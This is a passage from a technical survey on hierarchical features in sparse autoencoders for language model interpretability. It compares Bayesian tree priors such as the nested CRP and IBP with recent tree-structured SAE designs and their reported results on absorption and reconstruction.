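Even a unique dictionary would describe activations, not necessarily the properties that later layers use. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, note that the SAE loss measures only one layer's activations, not how the network transforms them. They study a set of numbers that summarise how activations change from layer to layer. They prove that these numbers are identifiable, but the corresponding directions predicted the effects of disabling parts of a model less well than ordinary principal components did.

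The dictionaries $\{p, c\}$ and $\{p, p+c\}$ describe the same activations for the comma. The choice between them depends on whether later layers respond to $p$ on all punctuation marks, including commas. Researchers can test this by removing $p$ from the activation at commas and checking whether this changes predictions that depend on punctuation in general.

In a related intervention, Zhang and colleagues added a parent direction to Pythia's activations, which made Pythia favour words for the parent category. Reversing the direction had the opposite effect. But adding a child direction had the same median effect as adding the parent's. In their model, each child direction contains the parent direction, so this experiment can't show whether the network uses a separate parent feature. They propose repeating it with the shared part removed from each child direction.

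## What happens when such priors are trained with neural networks?

Researchers have trained an nCRP prior together with a neural network, and the trees it learned from video frames and news articles looked sensible. But hand-set thresholds controlled the trees' size, and the general nodes near the root were hard to train. Nobody appears to have published work that fits an nCRP, IBP or Dirichlet process prior to a language model's activations. The closest experiments on these activations use simpler priors, and in one of them the sampling method hurt the results far more than the prior did.

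### The evidence lower bound

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. Write $q(z \mid x)$ for this distribution and $p(z)$ for the prior. Training maximizes the right-hand side of

$$\log p(x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

which is known as the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The first term rewards codes from which the decoder can reconstruct the input. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. The difference between the two sides of the inequality is the divergence between $q$ and the true posterior, so a better encoder makes the bound tighter. Because one encoder serves every input, this is amortised variational inference. An ordinary VAE uses a standard normal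 distribution as its prior, which leaves nothing to learn. With a tree prior, training also has to learn the tree.

The prior affects which latents the model uses. Suppose an on/off latent for "comma" has a 4% prior probability of being on, and the reconstruction noise has variance 1. The prior log-odds are −3.2, so "on" is the more probable state only if it lowers the squared error by more than 6.4. If it never does, the latent stays off. Now suppose the latent can be on only when its parent, "punctuation mark", is on. The relevant probability is then 40%, the share of punctuation marks that are commas. Once the parent is on, the comma latent only has to lower the squared error by more than 0.8. A tree prior could therefore make specific features easier to use, provided the model has already learned their parents.

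### Making stick-breaking differentiable

Gradient descent requires computing how a small change in the encoder's output would change a random code. For a normal distribution, the reparameterisation trick makes this simple by writing a draw as $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where the random noise $\varepsilon$ comes from a standard normal distribution. The gradient then passes through $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Stick-breaking is harder because its fractions follow Beta distributions, which in general have no formula this simple.

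Nalisnick and Smyth replaced the Beta distribution with the similar Kumaraswamy distribution. A draw from it is $(1-(1-u)^{1/b})^{1/a}$, where $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so gradients can pass through $a$ and $b$. The KL term then needs an approximation. Miao, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2017), in *Discovering Discrete Latent Topics with Neural Variational Inference*, avoided that by starting from a normal draw $g$ and squeezing it into fractions with the sigmoid function:

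$$\eta = \mathrm{sigmoid}(W^{\mathsf T} g).$$

Suppose the fractions are again 0.6, 0.5 and 0.25, which give pieces of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05. Raising the first input to the sigmoid by 0.1 lengthens the first piece by about 0.024 and shortens the next two by 0.012 and 0.003. Gradient descent can therefore adjust the whole stick at once. However, this construction loses the exchangeability of the Dirichlet process.

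Miao and colleagues also built a version without a fixed number of topics. A recurrent network, which computes each output from its previous state, produces the next fraction and the next topic. The program adds a topic whenever the latest one improves the ELBO by more than a set proportion, 0.00005 in their experiments. On a collection of newsgroup messages, runs that started with 10, 30 or 50 topics usually settled at 200 to 300. Perplexity was 825 on the newsgroup messages and 622 on Reuters news, compared with 937 and 918 for a hierarchical Dirichlet process.

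Stick-breaking probably wasn't the reason for that improvement. A neural model with 200 topics and no stick-breaking scored 830 and 602 on the same collections. Stick-breaking did keep the models stable when more than 400 topics were available, while the model without it got worse. But topics late in the stick were less coherent than early ones, probably because they received less gradient. The ordered SAE of Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with its later latents.

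### A nested CRP inside an autoencoder

Goyal, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Nonparametric Variational Auto-encoders for Hierarchical Representation Learning*, combined a VAE with an nCRP prior and applied it to video. Their model assumes that the data arises as follows:

1. Every node of the tree gets a vector, drawn from a normal distribution centred on its parent's vector.
2. Every video gets its own branch probabilities, drawn by stick-breaking at each node.
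3. Every frame picks a path using its video's probabilities, and its code comes from a normal distribution centred on the vector of the leaf.
4. A neural decoder turns the code into the frame's data.

Here, a video is like a document and its frames are like words. A video can use many branches of the tree, but each frame belongs to only one leaf.

Training alternates between one pass through the data, which updates the encoder and decoder with the tree fixed, and one update of the tree with the network fixed. The program uses a truncated tree, so it can calculate every path's probability for every frame instead of sampling paths.

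The tree updates are weighted averages. Suppose both variances in the model are 1. If a leaf's parent is at 0 along some coordinate and the leaf's nine frames have an average code of 10, the leaf moves to 9. An inner node moves to the plain average of its parent and children, so with a parent at 0 and children at 9 and 3 it moves to 4. An inner node therefore summarises its children, whereas an inner node in hLDA holds what its children's documents have in common. As in the model of Adams and colleagues, a "comma" node would contain the punctuation direction as well as its own.

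The program grows the tree by splitting any leaf whose frames spread beyond a threshold radius, and it removes leaves that hold less than a threshold fraction of the data. Goyal and colleagues used a validation set to choose both thresholds and the number of children per split. The prior allows an infinite tree, but these settings largely determine how large the tree gets in practice. The researchers did not report how many nodes their tree had.

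They used 1,241 labelled videos for training and 1,169 for testing, sampling one frame every five seconds. The inputs were 4,096 activations per frame from VGG-16, an image-recognition network, which the encoder compressed to 48 numbers. This was therefore an nCRP prior on a neural network's activations, though the network processed images and the codes were dense.

The researchers scored the clusters by giving each one the most common label among its training frames, then using these labels to classify test frames into 15 categories such as "fishing" and "parade". They averaged the results over three runs.

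| Method | Accuracy | Retrieval F1 |
|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | 34.9% | 32.4 |
| VAE with a flat mixture prior | 39.1% | 38.5 |
| VAE with an nCRP prior | 42.4% | 42.4 |

The nCRP version had the highest accuracy in eight of the 15 categories. How much of this comes from the tree is hard to tell, because splitting data into more clusters tends to raise this kind of accuracy, and the number of leaves is unknown. The nCRP version also had a better test log-likelihood than a VAE with a standard normal prior (−28,438 compared with −28,887). But this score contains only the reconstruction term of the ELBO, so it doesn't show that the tree prior fitted the codes better.

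The dataset did not label activities at both broad and narrow levels, so the researchers judged the hierarchy by eye. In one branch, a node for vehicles split into cross-country vehicles and vehicle repair, and vehicle repair split into bicycles and car wheels.

### The trouble with inner nodes

In *Hierarchically Clustered Representation Learning*, Shin, Song and Moon (2019) ran the released code for this model on two image datasets and two text collections. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on test data, where lower is better. Both tree models have three levels.

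| Dataset | VAE without a tree | nCRP autoencoder (2017) | Shin and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 231 | 719 | 203 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 1,960 | 2,970 | 1,843 |
| Reuters news | 2,559 | 2,643 | 2,555 |
| Newsgroup messages | 2,736 | 2,712 | 2,727 |

On three of the four datasets, the nCRP autoencoder did worse than a VAE with no tree. The researchers may not have tuned the nCRP autoencoder, a rival's model, as carefully as their own, but the differences on images are very large.

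Shin and colleagues identified several causes. Only leaves generate codes in the 2017 model, so the data influence inner nodes only indirectly, through their children. In their plot of the codes for Reuters articles, the inner nodes were bunched together in the centre. The model also gives every leaf the same fixed variance, so it can't represent clusters of different widths.

In their own model, every node can generate codes and has its own mean and variance. The model draws a path for each item from the nCRP, then a level on that path, much as hLDA draws a level for each word. A second encoder predicts each item's level proportions. The program grows and prunes the tree and merges paths that tend to receive the same items, but the analyst still fixes the tree's depth.

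These changes also improved the match between the learned tree and the datasets' own categories. The F-score rose from 0.201 to 0.225 on the photographs, from 0.413 to 0.455 on Reuters, and from 0.558 to 0.601 on the newsgroups, although the 95% intervals overlap for both text collections. The 2017 model still did better on the photographs and newsgroups than every method that built a tree without an nCRP. A model can therefore find a reasonable tree while fitting the data badly, so likelihood alone is a poor guide to a hierarchy's quality.

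A simpler version of the new model, in which all items shared one set of level proportions, assigned too many items to the leaves. Leaves have small variances, which give them a high density near their centres. In ten dimensions, halving the standard deviation multiplies the peak density by 1,024. As items move to the leaves, the shared proportions shift towards the leaf level, which makes items even less likely to be assigned to inner nodes. This resembles feature absorption, since specific nodes account for items that a general node should also help to explain. Giving each item its own proportions reduced the problem.

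The inputs also limit what a tree can find. Shin and colleagues trained on raw pixels from CIFAR-100, and the clusters mostly followed colour.

### Neural topic trees and neural buffets

A tree of unknown size needs parameters for nodes that don't exist yet. *Topic Modelling Meets Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a survey, describes a model that generates these parameters with a doubly recurrent network. One recurrence carries information from parent to child and the other from each sibling to the next, so the same network can produce a topic for any new node. The survey also describes a neural version of the gamma belief network, a layered Bayesian topic model that originally relied on Gibbs sampling. The neural version uses amortised inference, which makes it much faster on new documents. *A Survey on Neural Topic Models* (2024) lists a later model that combines a topic tree with nonparametric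 neural inference.

Branches can still go unused when training is fast. With $\gamma = 1$, the tenth child of a node receives on average 1/1,024 of the items that continue below that node, and the tenth child of that child receives about one in a million. If training starts from these prior probabilities, late branches get almost no gradient and may never learn a topic that would attract more items. Pruning then removes them, even if the data contained something they could have represented.

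One can train an IBP prior with similar tools. The stick fractions can come from a Kumaraswamy distribution, each feature's strength from a normal distribution, and each on/off switch from a smooth approximation such as the Concrete distribution. The approximation lets a switch take values between 0 and 1 during training, so gradients can pass through it.

Ignored latents are a serious risk here because IBP weights shrink quickly. The logarithm of the weight falls by $1/\alpha$ per feature on average. With $\alpha = 40$, the 1,000th feature has a typical prior weight of about $e^{-25}$. If the noise has variance 1, turning that feature on would have to lower the squared error by about 50 before "on" became more probable than "off". Exact inference could raise the weight if the feature were useful on 1% of tokens. Gradient training might not raise it, because a latent that is always off provides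 no evidence that it should have been on.

### What has been fitted to language models

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) is the closest published work to a Dirichlet process on language model activations. It fits a mixture of factor analysers, which divides activation space into regions. Each region has a centre and a small number of directions along which its activations vary. The model gives the probability that an activation belongs to each region. The analyst chooses the number of regions and the number of directions in each before training.

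A Dirichlet process could replace the fixed number of regions, and an nCRP could arrange them in a tree. Both extensions are untested. A tree of regions would still place each token on a single path. The directions inside a region let several properties vary at once, so tokens in a punctuation region could also differ in language and genre. But each region would have its own directions, so nothing would link the "French" direction in the punctuation region to the one in a region for nouns.

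### What sampling noise does to an SAE

In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) tested whether a VAE's random codes would help an SAE learn general features. Noise limits how much information a latent can carry, so they expected it to erase the fine distinctions between nearly identical latents first. Their variational SAE adds Gaussian noise to every latent value, keeps the $k$ values with the largest magnitude, and penalizes departures from a standard normal prior. They used a one-layer language model with 512-dimensional activations, 2,048 latents and $k = 256$, and trained most versions 13 times.

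They first tested the model without noise. With the variance fixed at 1, the standard code doesn't sample at all, and the KL penalty becomes half the sum of the squared latent values, known as an L2 penalty. The variational SAE should then be identical to a top-$k$ SAE with an L2 penalty, but in practice the two behaved very differently. Baker and Li traced the whole difference to five implementation details:

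- whether the penalty starts at full strength or increases gradually
- where the encoder applies its bias
- the initial scale of the decoder
- an adjustment to the decoder's gradients
- the distribution of the decoder's initial weights

Once all five matched, the share of variance explained by the two SAEs differed by 0.0003, too little to distinguish from random variation between runs. Before they matched, a researcher comparing the SAEs could easily have mistaken an effect of the initial weights for an effect of the prior.

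The L2 penalty doesn't favour a clean hierarchy either. In the comma example, suppose the comma latent's direction contains a share $t$ of the punctuation direction. At a comma, the squared latent values add up to

$$(1-t)^2 + (1+t^2) = 2 - 2t + 2t^2.$$

This is 2 with no absorption ($t = 0$) and with full absorption ($t = 1$), but 1.5 at $t = 0.5$, so a standard normal prior favours a comma latent that has absorbed half of its parent.

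When Baker and Li turned on the sampling noise, the share of variance explained fell from 90% to 33%. Removing the prior's penalty recovered only 3.9% of this drop, so sampling caused nearly all of it. The noise disrupted the choice of active latents. In a trained SAE without noise, the median gap between the weakest selected latent and the strongest rejected one was 0.0001, while the smallest noise the variational SAE allowed had a standard deviation of 0.05.

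They then ran the same token twice through a model trained with somewhat weaker noise. Each run selected 256 latents, but only about 50 were selected both times, compared with 32 expected by chance. About a quarter of the selected latents had a mean of zero and were selected only because of noise, so they can't have a stable meaning, whatever their prior.

An SAE that gives each latent its own threshold, instead of keeping a fixed number of latents active, failed differently. The set of active latents was more stable under moderate noise, but under strong noise only 122 were active on average instead of the intended 256. Even with the weakest noise, the SAE explained 78% of the variance, compared with 92% without noise.

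Baker and Li found no sign that noise pushed the dictionary towards general features. They suggest putting the randomness into the on/off decision, or using a prior that gives positive probability to exactly zero, as IBP models with separate switches and strengths do. The experiments cover one small model, one layer and one dictionary size, but the mechanism is simple enough that it could affect larger SAEs too.

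### Inference without an encoder

BeFOND, a model of on/off latents from Vafaii and colleagues, avoids this problem because it works directly with probabilities instead of sampling codes. It adjusts each latent to the others, which statisticians call "explaining away".

Most SAE encoders, including that of a Matryoshka SAE with fixed thresholds, calculate each latent from one projection of the activation. Vafaii and colleagues prove that if two feature directions partly overlap, no function of a single projection gives the exact posterior probability, even with an independent prior.

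A parent constraint would create the same difficulty for perpendicular directions. Suppose 10% of tokens are punctuation marks, 4% are commas, and the activation's component along the comma direction favours "comma" by 20 to 1. With independent latents, the posterior probability of "comma" is 45%, whatever the evidence about punctuation. With a parent constraint, it is 92% if the evidence favours "punctuation mark" by 100 to 1, and 0.9% if the evidence is 100 to 1 against it. An encoder for a tree prior would therefore have to combine evidence about a child with evidence about its parent.

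Better inference alone is not enough to close the gap in feature recovery. Vafaii and colleagues cite an experiment in which Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept an SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with step-by-step inference. The gap remained because the dictionary was the bottleneck.

Rare features are especially hard for dictionary learning because a feature active on 0.1% of tokens has, on average, a gradient a hundred times smaller than that of an equally wrong feature active on 10%. BeFOND uses natural gradients, which rescale each step according to how much it changes the model's probability distribution. Vafaii and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, this gives rare and common features the same learning rate. This would matter for a tree because its leaves are its rarest features.

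BeFOND was tested on synthetic data with known, correlated features. One experiment repeatedly reduced the number of dimensions, which made the features' directions overlap more. BeFOND's dictionary stayed closest to the true directions throughout, and none of its 4,096 latents became permanently inactive. Removing the interactions between latents reduced recovery, especially when overlap was high. In another experiment, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, BeFOND also did best at detecting the rarest quarter of the features.

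On Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND's advantage grew with dictionary size. Between 16,384 and 524,288 latents, its accuracy with a single latent rose by 1.8 percentage points, compared with about 0.6 for the Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs. At the largest size, it needed about six million training tokens to match a Gemma Scope SAE trained on eight billion. With five latents per classifier, the methods differed less.

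These results are not evidence for a tree prior, since BeFOND's own prior has no tree, and the language model tests didn't measure absorption.

### Replacing the independence prior

The two groups that objected to treating neighbouring patches or successive tokens as independent also replaced that assumption and measured the effect.

Mencattini and colleagues worked with image models, which compute one activation for each small patch of an image. They split a patch's code into a smooth part $s_i$, which should resemble that of its neighbours, and a local part for edges and small objects. Their prior adds a penalty proportional to

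$$\sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} w_{ij}\,\|s_i - s_j\|^2,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between two patches. A matching term encourages the local parts of neighbouring patches to differ.

They first tested this on synthetic data with known concepts. The data had smooth, local structure but did not come from their own prior, which would have made the test too easy. Across four types of SAE, the spatial version recovered the true directions better in 96% of matched comparisons on average. Compared with the same two-part SAE with the spatial penalty set to zero, it improved the F1 score for detecting active concepts by up to 6.9 percentage points, so the extra architecture doesn't explain the whole gain.

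On activations from DINOv2, an image model, the spatial version of a top-$k$ SAE raised a normalized F1 score for detecting labelled objects from 57.5 to 65.4, but it reconstructed the activations less well. The share of variance it explained was lower than the ordinary SAE's by 0.11 for broad patterns and by 0.37 for the finest ones. This loss may be acceptable if the aim is to find concepts, but the independent prior would have looked better if reconstruction error were the only measure.

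Lubana and colleagues found that in language models, the preceding 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation, so the codes of successive tokens are far from independent. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, uses attention to predict part of each activation from earlier tokens, then encodes the remainder with an SAE. Only the remainder has a prior that is independent across tokens.

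After training on Gemma 2 2B's activations for a billion tokens, the new method explained 79% of the variance on web text, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. On stories it explained 73%, and the SAE explained 72%. Its codes for the predictable part were also much more similar to the slowly changing part of the activations (0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the codes of ordinary SAEs were (0.35 to 0.37). Clustering these codes grouped a story's tokens into events and smaller events within them, while clustering SAE codes mostly grouped tokens by word.

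The events form a hierarchy of tokens, like the tree over items in the phylogenetic IBP, and do not show which features are more general. These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of the prior. The predictable part has a dense code and uses earlier tokens, whereas an ordinary SAE encodes each activation separately with only a few active latents. Some of the improvement could come from this extra information and capacity.

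## What do tree-structured autoencoders achieve without a Bayesian prior?

Three recent sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have parent links built into their design, and a fourth picks latents one at a time, which is meant to suit a hierarchy. They rely on penalties and gates instead of a prior over trees. One matches Matryoshka training on feature absorption and reconstructs activations better. The parent links are less reliable, because many children fire without their parents and some linked pairs have unrelated meanings. Designers still choose the number and size of the levels by hand.

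### Is a child's own part perpendicular to its parent?

The comma example assumed that $c$, the part a comma adds, is perpendicular to $p$, the direction for "punctuation mark". Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, give a reason to expect this. They require that adding a concept's vector to an activation makes the concept more likely in the output without changing the balance between the concepts below it. Adding "animal", for example, should not favour "bird" over "mammal". They prove that the vectors must then satisfy

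$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0,$$

so "bird" is "animal" plus a perpendicular refinement. The dot product applies after whitening, a linear transformation that gives the model's output vectors for tokens equal variance in every direction.

They tested this on WordNet concepts, using the final layer of Gemma 2B. Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06 on average, though individual word pairs varied by about 1.2. The cosine between parent and refinement directions was also close to zero.

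Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular too, so this result needs controls. When Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a random concept, the cosine moved far from zero. Shuffling the vectors among words left it near zero, because every bird word is also an animal word, and that overlap alone makes the refinement perpendicular. They then broke the overlap by estimating each concept from a separate random 70% of its words. The shuffled vectors now gave a cosine of about −0.2, while the real ones stayed near zero.

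*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* objects that whitening pushes all token vectors closer to perpendicular. The same method gave similar plots for joy and sadness, for invented categories with random members, and for untrained token vectors. The 70% control partly answers this objection, since the shuffled vectors went through the same whitening and still failed.

The geometry may also come from word co-occurrence, a simpler cause than a mechanism for handling categories. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. For an idealised binary tree, they prove that the main principal components of the word vectors separate broad categories first and narrower ones later. They found this pattern in Gemma 2B and in word2vec,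 a much simpler model based on word co-occurrence. The pattern may help explain why methods that order latents by importance tend to place general features before specific ones. But a component that separates plants from animals is positive for one and negative for the other, so it isn't a parent feature of either.

Both studies of Gemma used its output vectors, whereas SAEs usually work on activations from layers inside the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) also notes that the original method needs single-token concepts, so it can't place "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player". *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports measurements across layers. The cosine between child and parent averaged about 0.72, refinements were close to perpendicular to the parent, and sibling refinements had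 a cosine of about −0.30. In the comma example, the cosine between $p + c$ and $p$ is 0.71, so giving $p$ and $c$ equal lengths was realistic. However, a parent vector that is only the average of its children's vectors would also be perpendicular to their refinements on average, so this result doesn't prove that the model has a separate parent feature.

If the refinements really are perpendicular, this removes the ambiguity over how much of the parent belongs in the child's direction. Park and colleagues suggest that SAEs should have one latent for "animal" and others for what "mammal" and "bird" add to it. That arrangement corresponds to the dictionary $\{p, c\}$.

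### A small dictionary under each latent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built an SAE on this idea. It is a mixture of experts, a design in which each input uses only a few of many small networks. A standard SAE forms the top level and keeps the 32 largest latents. Each top-level latent also has its own small SAE, which works as follows:

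1. It projects the activation onto a few dimensions, four if it has 16 child latents and eight if it has 64.
2. It keeps only the strongest child.
3. It projects that child's contribution back to the full space and adds it to the parent's.

The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } 32} \Big( z_j d_j + \Pi_j^{\text{up}}\, \text{SAE}_j\big(\Pi_j^{\text{down}} x\big) \Big),$$

where $z_j$ and $d_j$ are the parent's strength and direction, and the two matrices $\Pi_j$ do the projecting. On a comma, the parent can supply $p$ and its child $c$. A child can't fire without its parent because the program never runs the small SAE of an inactive parent. The loss also includes the error of the top level alone, with a weight of 0.1, which has the same role as a short Matryoshka prefix.

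The gate saves a lot of computation. With 16,384 parents and 16 children each, the dictionary has 262,144 children, but the program evaluates only 512 of them per token.

Muchane and colleagues trained their tree-structured SAE on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using *Wikipedia* articles in many languages. With 64 children per parent, it reconstructed activations about as well as a standard top-$k$ SAE that needed four times the computation. This comparison favours the tree-structured SAE because it can have 32 parents and 32 children active at once, while the standard SAE has only 32 active latents.

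Absorption was lower than in the standard SAE and rose more slowly as the dictionary grew. The top-level latents also depended less on language. The researchers compared the eight strongest latents for English sentences with those for their French translations. On average, 8.4 latents appeared in only one of the two lists, compared with 9.8 for the standard SAE. The other five language pairs showed the same effect.

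The evidence for the parent links themselves consists of examples, such as a "marriage" latent with children for "divorce" and "engagement". Allowing only one active child per parent on each token suits mutually exclusive categories, such as types of punctuation mark, but it can't represent two independent refinements of a parent on the same token. Parents also can't share children, so a distinction that matters under many parents needs a separate latent under each.

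### A forest of linked SAEs

In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) learn the links between latents instead of building them in. They train four SAEs together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, and each SAE reconstructs the activation on its own. Every 5,000 training steps, they link each latent to a parent, the latent in the next smaller SAE whose encoder direction is most similar to its own. The 20% of latents with the weakest matches get no parent, so the links form separate trees.

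Two mechanisms make the links affect training. The first is a penalty on the difference between what a parent contributes to the reconstruction and what its children contribute together:

$$\Big\| f_{\text{parent}}(x) - \sum_{\text{children}} f_{\text{child}}(x) \Big\|_2^2,$$

with a weight of 0.01. The second randomly replaces some parents with the sum of their children during training, at a rate of 5%.

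These mechanisms produce a different kind of hierarchy from the dictionary $\{p, c\}$. The SAE that contains the comma latent has to reconstruct the whole activation, and the penalty pulls the latent's contribution towards its parent's. The latent therefore tends to contain both $p$ and $c$. Like the tree-structured stick-breaking model of Adams and colleagues, the forest organises split features and records which are related.

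Luo and colleagues trained the forest on 100 million activations from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 50 active latents at each level. As a baseline, they trained four SAEs of the same sizes separately, then linked them by the same similarity rule.

| Measure | Joint training | Separate training |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, average over levels | 71.3% | 71.4% |
| How often the parent fires when the child does | 76.9% | 66.2% |
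| How often the child fires when the parent does | 43.2% | 34.3% |
| Mismatch between parents and children (Hamming distance) | 21.3 | 36.1 |
| Absorption score with 2,048 latents | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Absorption score with 16,384 latents | 0.078 | 0.156 |

The Hamming distance counts how often a parent's activity disagrees with the rule that it should fire when at least one child does. Joint training improved every measure of the parent-child links with almost no loss in reconstruction quality, and it halved absorption in the largest dictionary. A language model that judged 5,000 parent-child pairs from example texts also accepted more of the jointly trained ones.

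Still, children fired without their parents 23% of the time. On Alibaba's Qwen3-4B model, the parent fired on only 35% of its child's activations, barely better than the 31% for separate training. The researchers say it is unclear whether such failures come from the method or from activations that aren't hierarchical. They did not compare their links with those of a Matryoshka SAE, so the results are better evidence for joint training than for this particular design.

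### When a parent covers its child by accident

The percentage of a child's activations on which its parent also fires is called activation coverage. It is the usual test for parent-child pairs, but high coverage doesn't guarantee a meaningful link. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, found pairs with perfect or nearly perfect coverage and no common meaning, for two reasons:

- **Some latents fire on too many tokens.** One latent fired on 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning, but it covered most of the more specific latents perfectly.
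- **Some latents fire weakly where they don't belong.** A latent for times, such as "today" and "morning", fired faintly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for political words looked like its child.

They found similar false pairs in a Matryoshka SAE. Bussmann and colleagues used a related measure to draw their trees after training, so some of the links in those trees may be accidental too.

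Cao and colleagues add a second requirement, the reconstruction condition. They train a linear classifier to detect the tokens on which the child fires and treat its weight vector $d^*$ as the child concept's true direction. The pair's score is

$$\min(d^* \cdot d_{\text{child}},\; d^* \cdot d_{\text{parent}}),$$

where all vectors have length 1. If $d^*$ points along $p + c$, the dictionary $\{p, c\}$ scores 0.71, while an unrelated parent scores about zero.

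The condition can't replace coverage, because an absorbed pair with directions $p$ and $p + c$ also scores 0.71 even though the parent never fires on commas. The researchers give a real example in which a latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the direction of a "Monday" latent better than the "Monday" latent's actual parent did.

A prior with a parent constraint would have the same weakness as activation coverage. Suppose "comma" is on for 4% of tokens. With $H(q)$ again the cost in nats of an independent latent with rate $q$, "comma" has these costs in three positions:

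| Parent of "comma" | Calculation | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| None | $H(0.04)$ | 0.168 |
| Unrelated latent, on for 20% of tokens and all commas | $0.2\,H(0.2)$ | 0.100 |
| "Punctuation mark", on for 10% of tokens | $0.1\,H(0.4)$ | 0.067 |

After 1,000 tokens, the unrelated parent is about $10^{29}$ times as probable as no parent, before counting the prior on the tree. The true parent is even more probable because it is on less often when "comma" is off. The posterior would therefore favour the true parent if the dictionary had a punctuation latent that fired on commas. If absorption had stopped that latent from firing on commas, the posterior would favour the unrelated parent, and more data would strengthen this error.

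A model could also satisfy the tree constraint by activating an unrelated parent very weakly, if the constraint requires only that the parent's activation be above zero. With noise of variance 1, activating a perpendicular parent at a strength of 0.1 lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.005 nats. The prior on strengths therefore matters as much as the prior on the tree.

### Matryoshka training with a gate

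Tree SAE, built by Cao and colleagues, divides its latents into two or four layers. Each latent has one parent, either in an earlier layer or at an imaginary root that is always active, and Tree SAE sets a latent to zero whenever its parent is inactive. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors from using the first layer alone, the first two layers, and so on. This is the Matryoshka loss, so Tree SAE is essentially a Matryoshka SAE with parent links and a gate. The layer sizes determine the prefix lengths, which were 1,536, 4,608, 13,824 and 24,576 latents in the main four-layer version. Cao and colleagues chose these lengths by hand.

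The nested loss helps with the reconstruction condition because the parent has to reconstruct the activation before the child adds anything. In a simplified model of one pair, the researchers show that an ordinary reconstruction loss permits a parent unrelated to the child's concept, while the nested loss discourages it. The nested loss doesn't eliminate such parents, since both examples of accidental coverage above came from Tree SAEs.

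The gate also limits training for latents under rarely active parents, and these latents may never fire. Tree SAE therefore moves inactive latents to new parents during training. A possible parent's capacity is the total reconstruction error on the inputs where it fires. The program assigns children one at a time to the parent with the highest capacity per child, counting the new child. If two parents have capacities of 12 and 5 and there are four children to assign, the winning values are 12, 6, 5 and 4, so the first parent gets three children and the second gets one.

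Like the nCRP, this rule tends to give more children to parents that more data passes through. But the total number of children is fixed, and the program moves only latents that haven't fired for 10 million tokens, so an active child stays where it is even if its parent is unsuitable. In one test, about 8% of the latents in one layer were inactive without reassignment, and almost none were with it. Even so, Cao and colleagues report that Tree SAEs generally have more inactive latents than other SAEs.

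The comparison used SAEs with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 5 activations of GPT-2 small over 500 million tokens, with averages of 32 to 80 active latents. Tree SAE was about as good as a Matryoshka SAE on absorption and splitting, and both were much better than a top-$k$ SAE. Tree SAE also reconstructed activations better than either. With 6,144 latents, it beat the Matryoshka SAE on absorption and splitting, but with 49,152 the two were similar.

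To score the links, the researchers sampled 100 parents from each SAE and checked whether the parent's and child's directions were both among the five that best matched the child's true direction. Tree SAE had substantially more such pairs than the other SAEs. This test measures the property that the nested loss and gate were designed to produce, so it favours Tree SAE somewhat. Human judgements of the pairs would be a more independent check.

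### Picking latents one at a time

The matching-pursuit SAE changes the encoder and has no parent links. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, designed it for dictionaries that are conditionally orthogonal, meaning that directions at different levels of the hierarchy are perpendicular, while those at the same level may overlap. The encoder starts with the whole activation and repeats three steps:

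1. Find the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with what remains.
2. Set its strength to that dot product.
3. Subtract its contribution.

After each subtraction, the remainder is perpendicular to the latent just chosen. If an activation is $p + 0.8c$ and the dictionary is $\{p, c\}$, the encoder picks $p$ first and then finds $c$ in the remainder.

On artificial data with 11 parent features, three of which had three children each, ordinary and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into children. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels separate but gave siblings directions that pointed partly away from each other. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the levels and the similarities between siblings, unless the siblings overlapped heavily. On activations from four image models, with dictionaries that had 25 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, the matching-pursuit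 SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs at similar sparsity.

These advantages did not extend to absorption in a language model. In GPT-2 tests by Cao and colleagues, the matching-pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction but more absorption and splitting than even the top-$k$ SAE, and its latents were less interpretable.

The greedy first step may explain this. If the dictionary contains $p$, $c$ and a unit-length latent along $p + c$, their dot products with a comma's activation are 1, 1 and 1.41. The encoder selects the combined latent, which leaves no residual, so the punctuation latent never fires. Subtracting the explained part helps only if the dictionary already separates the parent from the child's refinement. Costa and colleagues present their SAE as a way to study such structure, not as a generally better design.

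### What designers still choose

The table compares the choices in each design with what an nCRP-style prior would infer.

| Choice | Mixture of experts | Linked forest | Tree SAE | Matching pursuit | nCRP-style prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
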